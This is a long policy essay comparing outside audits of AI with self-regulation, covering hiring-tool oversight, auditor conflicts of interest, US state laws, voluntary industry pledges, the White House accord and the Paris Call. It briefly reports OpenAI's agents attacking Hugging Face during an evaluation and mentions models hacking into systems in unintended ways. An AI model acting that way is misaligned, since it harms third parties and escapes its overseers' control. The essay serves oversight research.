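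Software is easier to retest than implants. A vendor can keep a fixed set of application files with known correct scores and run the tool on them after every update. If the tool makes the same kinds and number of errors as before, the employer's last test of its reviewers probably remains valid. If new kinds of error appear, the employer needs to test the reviewers again. The certification body should hold some of the files itself, since a vendor that knows all of them could tune its tool to pass.

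### A profession that does not exist yet

Illinois will require audits from 2028 but has not specified who will do them. The Malackowskis point out in The Korea Times that many specialist evaluators have research relationships with the companies they would audit, and they treat such relationships as forbidden by the Illinois law. The law refers more narrowly to a shared financial interest, so it is unclear whether free access to a model would count. Even an independent auditor with enough time also needs an agreed method.

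New York's bias audits are an early example of auditing without an established profession. Some of the potential violations the Comptroller found concerned the quality of the audit, its data and method, or the auditor's independence. One published audit contained no results by race or ethnicity. Across all the reports in *Null Compliance*, employers left out 20% of the impact ratios, treating the groups as too small, which the city's rules allow. Auditors also often lacked access to the model and its training data because the employer leases the tool from a vendor. Readers cannot tell a careful audit from a careless one if the report lacks the detail a second auditor would need to reproduce its figures.

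The Malackowskis take comfort from two historical cases in which people agreed on how to measure something before a market came to trust the measurement. In the 19th century, the Chicago Board of Trade introduced standard grades for grain, so that a receipt meant the same thing to every buyer. In 1894, when electrical fires were destroying buildings and manufacturers vouched for their own products, an insurance investigator founded the laboratory that became UL to test electrical goods.

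The equivalent for human oversight would be a common test protocol that fixes the number and difficulty of seeded errors, the share of files that contain them and the time allowed per file. A score of 80% would then mean roughly the same thing at competing employers. Nothing comparable exists yet for many of the claims that frontier developers make about their models.

Licensing auditors would not be enough without such a protocol and someone to enforce it. Gujarat's auditors had licences, relevant degrees and a standard report format, but still falsified results.

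### Can liability, peer review and inspection fix this?

Defenders of outside auditing reply that older industries had similar failures and improved. The Malackowskis argue that every mature auditing profession ends up with independence from the client, measurable criteria, documentation that another professional can reproduce, and auditors who stand behind their conclusions. They have an interest in this view because they run an AI assurance company, but there is evidence for it. Auditors can now face large claims from victims, as TÜV did. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a body that decides who may audit US public companies, investigates auditors and fines them.

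Liability gives an auditor a strong reason to be careful when the harm is visible and traceable, as with a ruptured implant. A wrongly rejected applicant, however, rarely learns what happened and would have to prove that a better audit would have changed the result. Liability is also slow. French courts were still ruling on the PIP implant fraud 14 years after its discovery. For a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, the damages could far exceed an auditor's assets, so the threat of a lawsuit would not grow with the harm.

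Scholl adds that the penalties are often small. The accountants of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a $745,000 fine. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its customers, but he argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. AI has even fewer qualified auditors, so a regulator might hesitate to bar one.

These cases offer less support for peer review, in which auditors examine each other's work. Before the experiment in Gujarat began, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, but this knowledge changed nothing while false reports remained profitable. Peer review can spread good methods among auditors who want to use them, which would help a new profession, but it is a weak defence against a conflict of interest.

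Inspection of auditors has the best evidence behind it, provided that the inspector repeats part of the audit and doesn't only read the report. Rechecks were central to the Gujarat scheme, which could not have paid its accuracy bonus without them. In New York, the Comptroller re-examined 32 companies that the city had reviewed and found at least 16 more potential problems than the city had. But inspectors need money and expertise, and New York's enforcement department hardly used the technical specialists that the city already employed.

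The reforms that defenders cite also came after serious failures. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron collapsed, and the EU rewrote its medical device rules after thousands of women had received faulty implants. Those industries could recover from the failures that prompted reform, but recovery may not be possible after a failure of the most dangerous AI systems.

### Would California's rules have prevented these failures?

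California's rules for AI auditors, which apply from 2029, are the most detailed U.S. attempt so far to regulate the profession. They address some of the failures better than others.

| Failure | What the Californian rules provide | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The client chooses and pays the auditor | Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign someone who was recently responsible for the subject at the client | The client picks the most lenient auditor on the register |
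| Scope is too narrow | The report must state its limitations | The auditor discloses a gap and leaves it unexamined |
| Companies avoid the audit | Nothing, because the audits are voluntary | A company that expects a bad result does not order one |
| The certificate is out of date | Auditors keep reports for at least ten years | The company changes its system the day after the audit |
| No established profession | Registration, possible removal from the register, and proof of expertise for the higher tier | Two registered auditors use different methods and reach different results |

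The rules about auditors' earlier jobs are useful, because an auditor who designed a safeguard is unlikely to find fault with it. But these rules would not have stopped the false reports in Gujarat or the inflated credit ratings before 2008, because those auditors wanted to win the next contract. Gujarat's rules were stricter than California's in some respects, since they limited how many clients an audit team could take on and how long it could keep each one.

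Developers would find it harder to avoid audits if lawmakers adopted a mandatory system, which the governor asked experts to consider in his September order. It would also give every developer a reason to look for the easiest auditor, so the conflict over payment would matter more.

The state could deal with much of that conflict without choosing the auditors itself. The state agency could make it a criterion for verification organisations that they let it repeat a random share of their tests. It could announce the percentage in advance, as the regulator in Gujarat did with its 20%. The agency would need engineers who can run the tests and a right of access to the developers' systems. It could pay for both with a fee on every audit, collected in the same way regardless of the result.

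## Outside checks compared with self-regulation

Outside audits catch faults reliably only when somebody pays for rechecks and has the legal power to order them. Opponents of compulsory audits argue that developers would do better to spend the same effort on checking themselves. Human oversight is often a form of self-regulation, since an employer may choose its own reviewers, set their workload and the pass mark, and keep the results private. In the audit example, the employer had given its reviewers 43 seconds per file and an update had disabled their stop button, but nobody acted on either problem until an auditor came. Anthropic likewise decided from its own figures that most users of its coding agent no longer needed to approve each command. That decision may well have been right, but it did not require outside approval.

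Under the EU's AI Act, the vendor of a scoring tool only partly regulates itself. It applies the requirements and checks its own compliance, but lawmakers wrote the requirements and an authority can fine the vendor.

### The case for self-regulation

The National Law Review notes that companies building frontier AI have technical knowledge that regulators may lack. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and hire nearly 70% of new AI PhDs. She uses the figures to argue for publicly funded research institutes, but they also mean that a regulator would struggle to find staff today.

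A developer can know a system well and still judge it badly, though. Only OpenAI could retrieve the records of the Hugging Face attack, yet outsiders noticed gaps in the records it first selected. Developers also lack some relevant knowledge. The vendor of the scoring tool knows how the model works, but the employer knows how long its reviewers spend on each file, and an applicant may be the only person who knows that the tool has misread a diploma.

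Another argument is that rules age quickly. A European standard takes about six years to write, while Anthropic put four versions of its safety plan into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. This is a strong argument against rules that prescribe a technique, such as a particular filter, but a much weaker one against rules that require effective controls and an independent test of them. The National Law Review expects rules of the second kind to last longer. The European Commission drafted Article 14 in 2021, before AI agents were common, but its requirement that people can effectively oversee a system still makes sense for agents.

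According to the Commission's impact assessment, a vendor with €1 million in annual sales would spend an estimated 19% to 33% of one year's sales on setting up a quality management system and up to 0.75% on outside verification. A vendor with €100 million in sales would spend at most a third of one percent on the quality management system. The rules do favour large firms, but almost all of the burden comes from the requirements rather than the outside check. A small vendor that regulated itself equally carefully would still have to pay most of it.

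Human oversight can cost much more. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act estimated that a user of a high-risk system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on it. At an illustrative €25 an hour, €8,000 buys 320 hours of a reviewer's time, enough to check 3,200 applications at six minutes each. The scoring tool processes that many in a little over three days. The employer's two reviewers, each working 1,600 hours a year, would cost €80,000 a year. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that needs 14 auditor days over three years would cost about €21,000 at an illustrative €1,500 a day. That is less than a tenth of the reviewers' pay over the same period, so the employer would save little by skipping the audit.

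The largest frontier developers can easily afford the basic audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, and laws such as Illinois's exempt everyone else. The argument that outside checks cost too much is therefore strongest for small vendors in high-risk fields, but the EU already exempts most of them from outside assessment.

The best argument for self-regulation is that a weak certificate can be worse than none. Customers trust an outsider's statement more than a company's promise, so they may stop looking for faults themselves. TÜV's certificates accompanied PIP's breast implants for years, and top credit ratings reassured investors until 2008. An employer that buys an uncertified scoring tool may at least test it. But *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) warns that a company's public commitment can also create the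 illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing. The risk of false reassurance is therefore a reason to avoid weak certificates and to distrust promises that nobody can verify.

### The case for required outside checks

A developer that judges its own model is deciding whether it can make money from it. This conflict of interest can affect what outsiders learn. According to METR, for example, Anthropic understated its own acceleration in a public risk report. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The index also finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' consent. Hatheway points out that drug companies run their clinical trials under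 US Food and Drug Administration rules, and that AI has no equivalent.

An outside auditor also has a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays it, as the false reports in Gujarat showed. The conflict is smaller than the company's own because the auditor has less at stake in the product, but it shrinks much more if someone other than the company controls the auditor's pay and next contract.

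Competition adds pressure even on a developer that wants to be careful. Suppose two developers each have a model ready but lack one safeguard. If one releases its model while the other waits, it takes €50 million in sales from the other. Each release without the safeguard causes an expected €80 million of harm, mostly to outsiders, and the developer ends up paying €10 million of this. These illustrative figures give each developer the following results, in millions of euros:

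| | The rival waits | The rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the safeguard | 0 | −50 |
| Release now | +40 | −10 |

Each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does. Both therefore release and lose €10 million, when they would have lost nothing if both had waited. A developer in this position can sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggest that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

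A rule solves the problem only if it binds all the important competitors. According to the Future of Life Institute, leading developers have endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, but only if companies in several countries, including the US and China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms. Self-regulation cannot provide that verification, because each company would have to take its rivals' word that they had stopped.

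The example also shows how harm to third parties distorts the decision, because the developer ignores the €70 million of harm that each release does to outsiders. Such outsiders include a rejected applicant, who is not the scoring tool's customer, and Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. Liability could in theory correct this without any auditor. If each developer had to pay the full €80 million, releasing would lose it €30 million (50 − 80) when the rival waits and €80 million when the rival releases, so waiting would always be better. This is a serious argument for self-regulation backed by strict liability, but it fails where victims cannot trace the harm, as with a rejected applicant, or where the damages exceed what the developer owns, as with a catastrophe.

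The argument that outside checks build trust has less evidence. Hatheway cites a global survey by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI, and argues that independent evaluation builds confidence. The survey does not show that audits would reduce this wariness. It is also unclear whether they should, since more trust is only good if the audited systems deserve it. Required checks can at least inform wary people if someone publishes the results.

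### How companies kept their 2023 promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing by outside experts and protecting model weights. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, and nobody set up a way to monitor compliance.

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each of the 16 companies, using what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 363 of 480 answers, or 76%, and settled the rest by discussion with the whole team. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%.

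Scores varied widely between commitments, which the averages don't show. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights, and eight scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report faults. The second result is surprising because a reward works only if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of sharing non-public information with the government. Fourteen companies had a perfect score for labelling AI-made sound and images, many of them because they did not make any such content.

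A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and for most of the commitments the companies had never promised to publish any. A company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. The scoring was lenient in other respects. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The study has no baseline, so it cannot show whether the companies would have done the same without the pledge.

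The scores show that, more than a year after most companies signed, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. This does not prove that the companies broke the other promises. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that specify what counts as completion, fit the company's role (some signatories hardly develop models) and come with a progress report, for example after six months.

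This does not settle whether binding rules work better than voluntary ones. Wang and colleagues note that both kinds of AI policy are too new for much evidence on their strengths and weaknesses. New York City's hiring law is binding, yet researchers found few published audits and could not tell which of the remaining employers needed an audit. An unenforced legal duty can therefore also leave outsiders with little information.

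### The 2026 safety index and the weaker pledges

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than one set of promises. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Five companies answered the institute's survey. The table gives the overall grade and the grades for the two areas closest to self-regulation, which are safety plans (called "safety frameworks" in the index) and governance and accountability.

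| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute recommends that four of the nine companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) publish a full safety framework. It finds that the published frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who decides.

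These grades are expert opinions, and each expert's grades are confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, since their customers can add their own controls and anyone can examine the model. A company that publishes little also scores badly, whatever it does internally.

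The finding that the companies weakened their pledges depends less on the graders' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own initiative if a model approaches a danger threshold. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 already allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

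Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the 2023 version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this commitment with more flexible responses. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a comment quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The two developers in the table above reason the same way.

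An earlier change was smaller but more awkwardly timed, because it came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Version 2.2 of the company's policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next security level had to withstand. Anthropic first applied that level when it released Opus 4, so an auditor checking the release against the policy would have had to use the new, easier wording. Audits against a company's own safety plan, like those Illinois will require, have the same weakness unless the auditor also reports what changed in the plan and when.

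The revisions went in more than one direction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on outside review of its risk reports, and reviewers at METR have publicly disagreed with one of those reports. Anthropic also publishes marked-up copies that show most of its changes, so outsiders can criticise them. But none of those critics could prevent the change. A voluntary pledge is least reliable when it becomes hard to keep, which is also when the public needs it most.

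### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump called it "morally binding". Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
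2. An internal team makes sure that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of both the internal and the external teams and makes sure that the company fixes what they found.

Two of the four layers are self-regulation, and another belongs to the company's own board. Only the third layer brings in an outsider, an auditor who checks whether the controls work as the company intends. An AI company could pass the audit while monitoring only a tenth of its agents' actions, if that was all it intended to monitor.

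The board committee is useful because an auditor's finding often goes no further than the manager who receives it, and directors can overrule managers who want to release a model on time. But the National Law Review notes that the accord does not specify what the committee must do about a serious finding. The directors could read the report, record their concern and let the release go ahead.

The accord creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency. It also does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, who selects the auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company sees the report. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This is a little unfair, since competitors who rarely agree on regulation accepted outside audits in principle,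 and the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Few qualified groups exist and several already work for the developers, so most companies will probably hire someone they know, and the deadline does nothing to make that auditor independent.

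### The Paris Call

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and companies together on 9 November 2026 to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the signatories as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies and four civil society organisations. Signatories included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked four months earlier. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord.

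The Call covers more than the accord. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to have a way to shut them down. Governments, developers and researchers are to agree on a common evaluation method and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public collection. This would fill one of the accord's gaps by letting customers compare developers' results.

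The governments also promised to open confidential channels for employees who want to report serious risks, and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Confidential channels would have been relevant to the OpenAI employees who believe they lost their jobs over their contact with evaluators. Clearer liability matters for the developers in the earlier example, since uncertain liability is one reason a company may expect to pay for only a small part of the harm it causes.

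The Paris Call is not binding either. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or penalties. The law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau, quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, does not object to the content but expects it to fail without regulators to follow it up, "Because it hasn't worked before." The 2023 commitments support this view only in part. Leading developers published evidence for most of them and did worst on the points that were costly, secret or vaguely worded. Giving an outside evaluator access to unreleased models is costly and intrusive, so that promise may be the most likely to go unmet.

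Neither document gives an outsider the power to stop a release. If an evaluator found that a model helps people build a weapon, neither text would prohibit the developer from releasing it the next day. The developer might still be deterred, since the evaluator might publish the finding and any victims could use it in court.

### Designs between the two

Several proposals keep developers' knowledge and private auditors' speed but give the public more control. They differ in who sets the standard, who checks compliance, who pays for the checks, and who can stop a release.

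Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2023. The government would set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators, and require every AI company to buy the services of one. For recruitment tools, the required outcome might be that reviewers catch at least 70% of the diplomas the tool misreads while working at their normal speed. The private regulators would compete to find the cheapest and most reliable way to achieve and measure that outcome. They could also impose penalties, which Scholl considers an important difference from later versions. A regulator that can only punish a client by dropping it loses income each time it does so.

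Licensing private regulators addresses the concern that rules become outdated, because the regulators can update their methods while the required outcome stays the same. But this depends on a measurable outcome, which many claims about frontier models still lack. Companies also still have an incentive to choose a lenient regulator, and the government has to notice the leniency before it can withdraw the regulator's licence.

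Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, argues for its plan for licensed verifiers, which developers could use voluntarily in return for some protection from lawsuits. He says that deciding how much risk to accept is a political choice, while measuring whether a system meets that level is a technical task, and that separating the two could "insulate the facts" from politics.

Besides encouraging the shopping for lenient verifiers that Scholl predicts, protection from lawsuits can remove the deterrent that liability provides. In the earlier example, both developers preferred to wait when they were fully liable for the €80 million of harm. Suppose a certificate halves what they pay, to €40 million. Releasing now then brings a developer €10 million (50 − 40) if its rival waits and a loss of €40 million if the rival also releases. Waiting brings zero and a loss of €50 million in the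 same two cases, so both release again. The public is then safe only if the verifier insists on the missing safeguard. A verifier that does so can make the design work better than liability alone, because it prevents harm that a court could only compensate. Otherwise, victims also lose part of their compensation. A law could limit this risk by letting a developer use the certificate as evidence and leaving the decision to the court, as California's SB 813 does.

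Compulsory audits remove the developer's choice about whether to be checked, but in Illinois each large developer will still write the safety plan, hire the auditor and pay for the audit. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would originally have had the outside body judge the plan itself as well. Neither kind of audit stops a release unless someone with legal power acts on the report.

Three recent proposals in Congress would create that power. Hashim and colleagues describe a revised FRONTIER Act, a draft SAFE AI Act and a MONITOR Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced AI and can block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. None would override stricter state laws. Congress had passed none of them by early December.

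The US government already tests models directly, mostly by agreement. By May 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway doubts CAISI's independence because it describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. She also objects that it concentrates on national security and largely neglects other public concerns, such as privacy.

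Testing by agreement has still affected releases. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess its capabilities. The public got the model on 9 July. The government had acted more forcefully in June, when the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. It used an export-control directive, a tool for keeping sensitive technology from foreign rivals. The state can therefore already stop a release, but the law it used sets no safety standard for developers and does not provide for a public report.

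| Design | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who pays | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Self-assessment under the AI Act | EU law, with detail from standards bodies | The provider | The provider | The provider; authorities can order a product off the market |
| Regulatory markets | Government sets outcomes; private regulators write the methods | A licensed private regulator that the company picks | The company | In effect the private regulator, since a company must have one |
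| Freedman's licensed verifiers | Government | A licensed verifier, if the developer opts in | The developer | Nobody; a developer that fails loses its legal protection |
| Compulsory audit, as in Illinois | The developer, in its own safety plan | An auditor that the developer hires | The developer | Nobody, through the audit itself |
| Direct government testing | Government | Government staff | Mostly taxpayers | Today the developer, unless export controls apply; under the bills in Congress, a federal regulator |

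In four of the six designs, the company that wants to release the model either checks it itself or selects who does, and in a fifth it chooses whether to have a verifier at all. Only government testing takes these choices away from the company entirely, but the officials who judge the model may also want it for the armed forces or want it to beat China's. Hatheway's answer is a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and a mix of public and philanthropic money. They would test models before and after release and publish their results, but they would need a legal right of access, because today they can get access only from the companies they want to examine.
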